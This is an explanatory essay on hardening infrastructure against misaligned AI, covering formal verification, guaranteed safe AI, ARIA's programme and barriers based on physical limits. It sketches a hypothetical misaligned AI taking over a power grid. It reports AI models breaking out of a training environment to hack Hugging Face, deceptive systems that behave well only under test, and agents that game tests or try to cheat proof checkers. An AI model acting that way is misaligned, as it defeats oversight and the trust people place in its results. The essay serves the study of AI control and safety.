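# Hardening the world against misaligned AI: can secure infrastructure replace alignment or only support it?

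## What hardening the world means and how it differs from alignment

Hardening the world means changing things outside an AI system, such as power stations, software, laboratories and institutions, so that an attack by the system, or by people using it, is less likely to succeed or does less damage. Alignment, the better-known strategy, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, so that it does not attempt harm at all. People who propose hardening assume that alignment could fail somewhere, and they hope that a world with fewer weak points would survive the failure.

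An attack on a power grid shows the difference. Suppose a company uses a misaligned AI system to maintain its software, meaning that training gave the system an aim its developers did not intend and would reject, such as keeping itself running whatever its operators decide. The system tries to take control of the regional grid because that would give it a great deal of bargaining power. It steals an engineer's password, enters the grid operator's office network, crosses from there to the network that runs the substations, and sends commands to the industrial computers that control the circuit breakers. Then it locks the operators out. This sequence, from the stolen password to the blackout, is an attack route.

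People could have stopped this attack in two ways. The developers could have trained the system to have no such aim, which is alignment. Or the grid operator could have hardened the grid by making the stolen password useless without a physical key, cutting the link between the office and the substations, and keeping crews who can work the breakers by hand. Hardening leaves the system's aims unchanged and stops the attack by making one of its steps fail.

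Parts of this route are already in use. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that American agencies warned in August 2026 of unidentified attackers preparing to exploit Siemens programmable logic controllers, the small computers that control pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries. The attackers used AI-generated scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report, describes an intrusion in early July in which attackers sent out open-source AI agents in twelve waves, with up to eight sub-agents dividing the work, and broke into at least seven energy companies. By October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) was reporting new research that supports the claim in its title.

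Humans chose the targets in those intrusions, whereas nobody asked the misaligned system in the example to attack. There is a partial precedent for an AI attacking unasked. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to complete an evaluation. The same report covers a series of attacks on small American water systems, with no evidence that AI was involved. Most of those systems had controllers exposed to the open internet with default or weak passwords, so some hardening is as simple as changing a password.

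A new password is not enough protection against a much more capable attacker. The writers who worry most about misaligned systems are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at almost every mental task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets the bar a little higher, at AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". These writers fear a catastrophe, which in this debate means harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, such as mass death or the lasting loss of human control over events. The most extreme case is what Nick Bostrom (2009) calls an existential disaster, which either causes the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A blackout of a few hours falls far short of this, but one that an attacker can sustain for months might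 be a step towards it.

Alignment and hardening also differ in what they cover. Successfully aligning an AI system prevents it from attacking the grid or anything else, even by methods nobody has thought of, but does not change other companies' systems. Hardening the grid protects it against any attacker who uses the blocked route, whether a misaligned system, a criminal gang or a foreign state, but does not protect the waterworks. A defender can close a route by blocking a single step of it, but an attacker needs only one route that is still open.

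*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes more finely between the points where people can intervene. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone or something uses it dangerously, a first harm results, and wider damage follows. The paper calls measures at the first two stages capability-modifying. This category is wider than alignment because it includes restricting who may have a model as well as training the model to behave well. Measures at the last three stages are called adaptation, and they avoid the dangerous use, defend against the first harm or remedy the wider damage. For a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples include better detection of intruders (avoidance), AI-assisted cyber defence (defence), and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair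 (remedy). The paper compares this division to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

The map also applies to misaligned systems, with one reservation. Bernardi and colleagues' infrastructure example concerns terrorists who use AI, and the avoidance measures they list for it include international justice agreements. The prospect of prison may deter a person, but it is hard to see how it would deter a misaligned system.

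### Containment at the source and at the point of harm

Hardening is easy to confuse with containment at the source, an older proposal to confine a dangerous AI where its developers build it. In the example, the company would run the AI on a computer with no outside connection, so the AI could not reach the engineer's password. Neither approach changes the AI's motives. Containment at the source puts barriers around the AI, whereas hardening puts them around the things it might attack and so contains it at the point of harm.

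Where the defences are placed matters most when there are many AI systems. Isolating the computer an AI runs on protects the world from that system, but not from a stolen copy or from a rival developer who does not isolate its own systems. Defences around the possible targets work wherever the attack comes from. If these defences worked fully, they would deal with misaligned systems and also with obedient ones in the hands of a hostile government. But this approach needs far more defences, since a developer has a handful of data centres to secure and a modern country has an enormous number of things worth attacking.

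For years both kinds of containment had a poor reputation among people concerned with AI risk, partly because of a game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, played a boxed AI in a private text chat and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper, who had resolved beforehand to refuse, to let it out. He succeeded with his first two gatekeepers and, by his later count in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, won three games out of five. The moral was that "Humans are not secure systems", and many drew the wider conclusion that effort should go into alignment.

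Five games are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Yudkowsky himself called the results anecdotal, and his published rules allowed only one gatekeeper, leaving committees for others to test. The games also tested whether a person would let an AI out of a box, not whether an AI already outside could wreck a well-protected substation. Persuasion still matters, though, wherever an employee controls access.

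A more practical objection to boxing an AI is that isolation rules out many of its most valuable uses, such as self-driving cars. Anders Sandberg makes this point in *Differential Technology Development* and judges that controlling a smart system's motives looks far more feasible than keeping an unruly one boxed up. His argument counts against containment at the source, but less against hardening, which allows the AI to be used in the outside world.

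### Where the idea came from

The reasoning behind hardening predates the present debate. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He wanted defences against self-replicating nanomachines to be in place before many independent powers could build them as weapons. In biotechnology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons.

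Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, since it could help build defences against the others. He thought that getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence itself. So when he introduced the principle of putting defence first, he did not offer it as a way to survive a hostile superintelligence. Later writers extended the principle to that case, and they need their own arguments for doing so.

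Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a general tool for research policy and named three kinds of technology worth advancing. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing the risky technology, as seat belts and airbags do for cars. Substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal. In these terms, alignment is a safety technology and hardening is a defensive one. For AI, Sandberg wants alignment to arrive early.

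His clearest example of a defence built ahead of its threat is encryption. A full-scale quantum computer would break nearly all the ciphers now in use, so cryptographers are preparing replacements before one exists. The example is encouraging, but the method works here because the threat is specific, experts saw it coming years ahead, and the remedy acts directly on it. Sandberg expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies such as AI, because their effects are so hard to predict. New ciphers close only one route of attack, so the analogy supports hardening individual routes more than it supports the hope of closing them all. Sandbrink and colleagues are similarly modest, presenting their approach as one lens among several and not as a replacement for the wider governance of innovation.

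### The barriers on offer

Proposals for hardening draw on a fairly small stock of barriers.

- Formal verification would give the grid's software a mathematical proof, checked step by step by a computer, that it meets a written statement of what it must and must not do.
- Guaranteed safe AI would admit an AI system, or a piece of its work, only with a checkable safety guarantee relative to a stated model of the world.
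- Barriers built on physical and mathematical limits would confront the attacker with tasks that intelligence alone may not make easier, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their work at the think tank RAND, look for such limits in computation, information theory and the manipulation of matter.
- Rules that require the consent of several people would mean that an AI which had won over one employee still could not open the breakers.
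- Defensive technologies such as vaccines and sensors would blunt particular weapons, and speeding them up is the core of defensive acceleration, the programme of Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.
- Spare capacity and repair plans would shorten the damage once an attack had got through.

### Three claims about what hardening can do

Supporters of these barriers variously imply that hardening could replace alignment, back it up, or give researchers more time to work on it. These claims need very different evidence, and a good argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

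The most ambitious goal for hardening is to replace alignment. Hardening would then be a theory of victory, a term from military planning used here for an account of how a set of actions would make the world lastingly safe from AI catastrophe. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, requires an end state that reduces the risk to a negligible level and keeps it there, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The path to that state must also be plausible and specific enough for people to act on. An expected time to failure of a thousand years corresponds to roughly a one in a thousand chance of failure each year.

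To meet that standard without alignment, hardening would have to close every route to catastrophe, including routes through technologies that do not exist yet, and keep them closed as attackers improve, all without relying on AI systems whose motives are in doubt. However good the engineering, it could still fail if there are "recipes for ruin", which the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* as technologies that could threaten civilisation and are trivial to make once someone knows how. Nielsen finds Buterin's programme very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he considers it a good start that does not address the central long-run problem.

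Few supporters of hardening argue that it could replace alignment. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible, but they do not claim that perfect defence is possible. The essay *AI governance needs a theory of victory* accepts that defensive acceleration would be secure if it succeeded, but doubts that governments and companies would achieve it. It suggests that defensive acceleration may work better alongside another strategy, such as a moratorium on AI development.

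Hardening has to meet a lower standard as a backup to alignment than as a replacement. It must prevent a worthwhile share of the catastrophes that would follow when alignment fails or when somebody does not attempt it, but it need not stop every attack. Bernardi and colleagues give reasons to expect such cases. The computing used to train OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, the number of developers grows. Some will release models without safeguards, users can cheaply strip safeguards from other models, and thieves can steal models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a related proposal from RAND, would have the United States build resilience against strategic disaster whatever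 course AI takes, without trying to win the AI race or slow it.

Anyone who claims that hardening can back up alignment has to show that the two fail separately. Suppose a grid operator uses an AI system to write and check its security software, and that system has the same flaw as the AI attacking the grid. A single fault would then defeat both alignment and hardening. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it would leave the grid much less safe than the number of its defences suggests.

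"Buying time" can refer to very different lengths of delay. Vermeer and Heitzenrater use it for delay during an attack. Each barrier forces the attacker to use more time, computing power or energy and raises the chance of detection, so that defenders can observe, respond and adapt. For the grid, that might mean an hour to disconnect a substation. Alignment researchers need years, and to give them that long, hardening would have to prevent catastrophe through several generations of increasingly capable AI, which is much more than slowing down one intrusion. New defences would have to be in place before the first system that could get past the old ones, and somebody would have to use the delay to make progress on alignment. If developers used it to build stronger systems at the same pace as before, the attackers would become more capable and the problem of their motives would be no closer to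 being solved.

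## Machine-checked proofs as a barrier to a smarter attacker

Most security measures make an attack more difficult, so a sufficiently capable attacker may get past them. Formal verification is meant to provide a stronger guarantee, a computer-checked proof that a system meets its written requirements, called its specification. If no input can make a program break its specification, even a superintelligence cannot find one.

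Suppose the controller in an electrical substation receives messages from a control room. Each message begins with a number n, the length of the data that follows, and the controller copies the data into a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes. Without a length check, data longer than 64 bytes would spill into the neighbouring memory, where an attacker could use the extra data to replace the controller's instructions. The specification therefore requires that the program never write outside its buffer.

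1. Read n, a whole number that cannot be negative.
2. If n is greater than 64, discard the message and stop.
3. Otherwise copy byte i of the data into slot i of the buffer, for each i from 0 to n − 1.

The buffer's slots are numbered 0 to 63. The program writes only in step 3, and only to slots 0 through n − 1. It reaches step 3 only when n is at most 64, so every slot it writes to is inside the buffer.

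A tester can check how the program handles only some of the possible messages. Just 64 bytes of data can take 2<sup>512</sup> different values, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the attacker needs only one that the tester missed. The proof covers all of them, including messages no human would think of sending.

Attempting a proof also exposes mistakes. Suppose the programmer had allowed n to be negative and used a library routine that expects a positive number to do the copying. A message with n = −1 passes the check in step 2, because −1 is less than 64, but on a 32-bit machine the routine reads the same bits as 4,294,967,295. Anyone trying to prove this version safe would get stuck, because the proof requires n to be at least zero and nothing in the program ensures that.

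Real proofs have the same form but are much longer. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data-compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs.

A proof can be very hard to find, but checking it is easy because the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of MetaMath, a proof system that covers all of mainstream mathematics. Its checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof, while the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared the search to looking for a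 needle in a haystack, which is much harder than recognising the needle once it is found.

Splitting a proof into parts makes the search far easier. With two choices at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion candidates, but dividing the problem into two independent halves of 20 steps leaves only about two million to try. AI systems that are good at choosing the halves can therefore find proofs that blind search never would. A small trusted checker can test the result, so the defender does not need to trust whoever produced it.

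### Proof-carrying code and the "only path"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to use this asymmetry throughout society's infrastructure. They consider alignment valuable but inadequate, since malicious people can modify open-source AI whatever its developers intended. Their alternative starts with proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. This is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Provably compliant hardware would run only software with such a proof. Provable contracts would extend the principle to physical actions. Secure hardware inside a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check that an action meets a formal rule before the device carries it out. Further contracts would govern how people may change the rules, for instance by a vote.

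Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not output a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans. The data centre would not run an uncertified AI, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off to spread the virus. In the previous section's terms, this combines containment at the source with hardening at the point of harm. They would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

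AI would write the code and the proofs, but never the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the software people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, which are too messy inside to verify. A network would discover a useful method, and then it or another AI would translate the method into ordinary code. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. If he is wrong, companies would have to give up much of what makes their systems useful, which few would do willingly.

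The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area). The argument rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful AGI may well find that way and, if malicious, will use it.

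This argument doesn't fully support the subtitle. A safe system has a proof of its safety, but the shortest one may be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof isn't necessarily flawed. A flaw can also be useless to an attacker. For example, no one can prove that an outsider will never open a digital lock with a 256-bit key, because a lucky guess would open it, but each guess has only a one in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of being right. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this kind of cryptography themselves. Their narrower claim that only a proof gives a guarantee is better supported. But someone who would settle for a one in a thousand chance of failure each year, roughly the standard for a theory of victory, could accept other kinds of evidence.

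### Guaranteed safe AI

Both men co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which defines a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

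For an AI that balances a power grid, the world model might describe how the grid's frequency responds to changes in supply and demand. The specification might require that the chance of the frequency leaving its safe band be less than one in a million per year, and the verifier would have to show that the AI's decisions keep to this limit. The guarantee can be a complete proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computing power.

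The paper argues that testing alone cannot support high confidence. OpenAI had experts examine ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The paper offers bridge-building as a model of progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge engineers do not face an intelligent opponent looking for weak points in their calculations. Theory gave them good estimates with a margin for error, which is less than a guarantee against such an opponent.

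The most demanding part of the definition is that the world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, they should over-approximate by allowing for more than can really happen. For the grid, they might let demand jump anywhere within a wide range. Any error is then on the safe side, but the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve.

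### What verified systems have withstood

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what the specification requires. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines took two person-years. Proving the code correct took another eleven person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof, and the team spent nine more person-years on its tools. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, give lower figures of 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, presumably because they count fewer of the proofs. By both counts, each line of code needed more than twenty lines of proof. On the standard test of passing a message between programs, seL4 was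 only slightly slower than an unverified rival, taking 227 processor cycles against 206.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether such software withstands attack. At the start of its HACMS programme, a "red team" of professional hackers had six weeks with several vehicles and their documentation and source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. While a small quadcopter was in flight, they told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then steered the quadcopter themselves.

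Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The red team spent another six weeks on it, again with the source code, and failed to break in.

Few owners can replace all the software on a machine, so in the harder second phase the engineers used seL4 to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two compartments. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other ran ordinary unverified Linux with a camera application. The engineers gave the red team full administrator rights in the Linux compartment. During a flight, they wrecked the camera application but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The red team also failed against a Boeing helicopter with a similar design, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

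We cannot tell from six weeks of work by human hackers what a superintelligence would find. Defenders have to rely on the proofs for that, and the programme did not require these to cover physical attacks or faulty hardware. The second phase is still encouraging for hardening, because it showed that a small verified core can protect a machine even when an attacker controls much of its other software. Fisher and colleagues compare adding such a core to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. A grid operator could protect its substations in the same way without proving anything about most of its software, although installing the new core everywhere would take time.

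### How AI has made proofs cheaper

The proof for one small kernel took eleven person-years, so proofs written by people could never have protected more than a few systems. Tegmark therefore hopes AI will write them. In a 2025 talk he described "vericoding", in which a human writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. He reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

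These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored. They are the share of tasks that at least one of nine AI models solved, which is higher than any single model's share. Each model had five attempts on most tasks.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Rust (with the verifier Verus) | 30.9% | 44% |
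| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Tegmark also said that success on an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, but this compares one model's score with the combined score of several. The best single model reached 89 per cent, which is still rapid progress. Most of the vericoding tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

Later results depend heavily on how hard the tasks are. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a single system that verified 725 of 782 programs in the same set of existing Dafny programs. *AlgoVeri* (2026) set harder problems based on classical algorithms, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43 per cent in Dafny but only 12 per cent in Rust or Lean. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows general-purpose models failing on a typical seL4 theorem that human experts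 prove in three steps.

Infrastructure runs on large programs, and Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, tested AI agents on programs closer to that scale. They prepared 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total and gave the agents 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87 per cent of the specifications but finished only 27 of the projects. The number of finished projects matters more for security, since any unproved specification may hide a flaw. The agents did worst on properties of a whole system, such as whether an output accounts for every relevant input. Proving these requires discovering general facts and building many proofs on them, and the weaker agents often never started on the hardest ones.

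Companies with more resources went much further in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in work with the verification company Theorem. The proofs concern the compiled code that computers run, and writing them uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). In November, Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions, in over three million lines of Lean (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). A year earlier, Tegmark had said his own team was working on verifying Signal.

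The seL4 team produced about 44,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, the Signal proof would have taken nearly 70 person-years and the proofs for the libraries about 4,000. The comparison is rough, because machines may write longer proofs than people and because security properties are weaker than the full correctness proved for seL4. Even so, finding proofs plainly takes far less human work than it did.

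Mathematics provides similar evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and about 45 per cent of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Mathematics is easier to verify than infrastructure, though, because a theorem usually has a short statement that experts agree on. Before anyone can prove that a grid controller works correctly, somebody has to work out what it should do in every situation.

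### ARIA's change of course

*Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme based on these ideas, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as supply chain management. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that releases an AI's output only after verifying it.

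In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its competition to fund a dedicated team developing specialised AI for the programme, and moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved so fast that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to emerge without a dedicated team. As a possible demonstration, he proposed a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

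The revised programme thesis of May 2026 dropped more of the original plan. In it, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*), judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. On its programme page, ARIA adds that events had disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

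ARIA has in effect moved from containing AI at the source to hardening, which does not need every AI developer to cooperate. Its stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, so the change does not show that gatekeepers are technically impossible. But it means that one of the main public funders of guaranteed safe AI no longer expects the world to adopt that approach in time.

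### Where a proof stops protecting

A proof guarantees only what its specification requires, and only if its assumptions are true. Suppose an attacker sends the substation controller a message with a stated length of 64 bytes but only one byte of data. Step 3 copies 64 bytes anyway, so the other 63 come from whatever follows the message in memory. Every write stays inside the buffer, as the specification requires, so the proof remains valid. If the controller then repeats the data in its reply, the attacker receives 63 bytes of the controller's memory, possibly including a password. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014, leaked secret keys from the widely used OpenSSL software in much this way. A second requirement, that the program never read past the end of a message, would prevent the leak, but someone has to think of adding it to the specification.

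A system can meet its specification and still let an attacker in. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a stolen password is a valid credential, and the attack on the grid in the previous section began with one. Other specifications are hard to write. Fisher and colleagues note that there is no concise definition of a correct microkernel, and suggest this is one reason seL4 took so much effort.

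AI makes gaps in a specification more dangerous, because a system under pressure to satisfy the specification will find them. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had specifications that translated the originals poorly. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

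Hardware is another weak point. Proofs about software usually assume that the processor works as its manual describes, but fast processors also start later steps before earlier ones finish. While the substation's processor is still checking whether n is greater than 64, it may predict that the message will pass and begin step 3 early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program's official behaviour still matches the proof. But the discarded work changes which data sit in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can sometimes deduce secrets by timing later operations. Researchers disclosed attacks of this kind, known as Spectre, in 2018. An ordinary proof does not rule them out, because it does not model timing or the processor's predictions. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware with its own proofs, but they list the framework for building it among the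 problems still to solve.

Verified software also depends on unverified code around it. In 2011 researchers led by John Regehr used randomly generated programs to test C compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Those bugs were in a part that its developers had not yet verified and in their model of the hardware. The team found none in the verified middle of the compiler after about six years of processor time, though every other compiler they tested had bugs there. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. Most were where verified code met unverified code. Verification had worked where engineers applied it, so a clever attacker would look for flaws outside the verified code.

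Even the checker can fail. The Xena post mentions a soundness bug in Lean, an error that could let the checker accept a false proof, and warns readers to run further tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. AI systems do try to cheat. In Vero, 14 per cent of the best agent's remaining failures were attempts that the graders rejected for cheating. Running each proof through several independently written checkers makes it less likely that one bug will let a false proof through. A checker is also far smaller than the millions of lines of code it tests, so it is easier to get right.

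### Proofs about the physical world

These limits apply even to software, which has a precise description. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about drones, laboratories and social systems, where the objections are more fundamental. A proof concerns a mathematical model, and no model captures everything about a physical object. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check part of the computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered errors in the design, but a faulty transistor or a gust of wind could still have made the landing fail.

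Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence could do inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated only twenty minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, and simulating them would also require accurate data about their starting state. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that such proposals would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

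Even a perfect proof about a synthesiser would not show that the machine a buyer receives matches the one in the proof. The manufacturer could have made a mistake or hidden a back door, and finding out might require taking the machine apart. Ammann lists a version of this problem among the programme's open challenges.

Defenders of the approach reply that engineers can design new systems so that proofs about them are manageable, as they already design bridges to be calculable, instead of verifying the world as it is. The basic physics of everyday objects is well understood, and engineering has reliable approximations built on it. Tegmark and Omohundro consider putting firm limits on the errors in those approximations a key challenge, while Dalrymple and colleagues would allow for the errors with deliberately pessimistic models. Defenders also expect AI to speed up the work, and in the autumn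 of 2026 it did speed up finding proofs. There is much less evidence that AI can supply the models and measurements, which sceptics always considered the harder part. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that turning an AI's knowledge into verifiable code may require AGI, which some researchers would consider too late.

The reply is convincing for machines that people design, such as locks and circuit breakers, as long as the specification is modest. A synthesiser could come with a proof that its software refuses any order without two authorised signatures, or any sequence that matches a list of known pathogens. Neither proof would show that the synthesiser's products are harmless. An AI could get past the list by designing an entirely new pathogen, but the signature rule would still require two people to approve the order.

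Proofs are much better suited to protecting a target than to certifying that an AI's actions are safe. To prove that no message can take over a substation's controller, engineers need a model of the controller and the messages it can receive. Proving that an AI's output will harm nothing would require a model of everything the output might affect, including undiscovered flaws in other people's software. A gatekeeper for powerful general-purpose AI needs the second kind of proof, while hardening can achieve a great deal with the first. An attacker could still steal an engineer's password, which proofs can't rule out because there is no specification of people's behavior to check.

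## Barriers that rest on physical limits and on the consent of several people

A verified controller will still accept commands from an attacker who has a valid password, so the grid operator also has to protect its secrets and the people who know them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose basing this protection on limits that apply to every attacker, however intelligent. An AI cannot carry out a computation that needs more energy than it can obtain, infer a secret from data that contain no information about it, or move a switch it cannot physically reach. They offer this as a hypothesis for security engineers to test.

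Vermeer and Heitzenrater take their method from ordinary security engineering. It has four layers. Primitives are building blocks grounded in mathematics or physics, such as a cipher or a physical gap between two networks. Protocols are the rules for combining them, for example that a substation obeys a command only if it arrives encrypted and in the right order. Practices keep the protocols usable, because engineers who need twenty minutes to enter a key will soon start leaving it in the machine. A threat model describes precisely what the attacker can do, and a system is secure only relative to that description. Nobody knows what a superintelligent attacker could do, so they assume stronger and stronger attackers and ask which defences remain.

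### How firm the limits are

The most familiar physical limits are on computation. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* lists Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, among the physical constraints on any AI. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. If a computer at room temperature erased one bit for each key it tried, trying them all would take more than a trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. Reversible computers, which erase almost nothing, could in principle avoid using this energy. A quantum computer would need only about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, but at a billion billion steps per second, these would still take about ten trillion years.

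These figures apply to guessing, but a clever attacker would look for a shortcut. Everyday ciphers are thought secure because nobody has published a shortcut, but there is no proof that none exists. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives only limited help. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that the theory's results mostly concern methods that must solve every instance of a problem as the instances grow, whereas a particular instance may have some regularity that makes it easy.

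In 2022, two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, a candidate cipher for resisting quantum computers whose design was more than ten years old. They found a mathematical shortcut that let them recover a key in about an hour on a single processor core. A superintelligence would presumably find more such shortcuts than people do, so computational limits protect much better against brute force than against new mathematical insights.

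Limits on manipulating matter have a similar weakness. An AI needs a machine or a person at the site to open a breaker that has no network connection, and getting one there takes time. But this limit fails if the defenders have missed a connection. The limits from information theory are the strongest of the three kinds because they hold even against unlimited computing power.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

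Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with a story in which an AI called AIvan tries to read a message from Alice to Bob. At first AIvan can find keys stored on their computers, so Alice and Bob move the keys offline. They add Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks the faint radio signals electronic equipment gives off, and adopt post-quantum ciphers, the family to which SIKE belonged. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is truly random and as long as the message.

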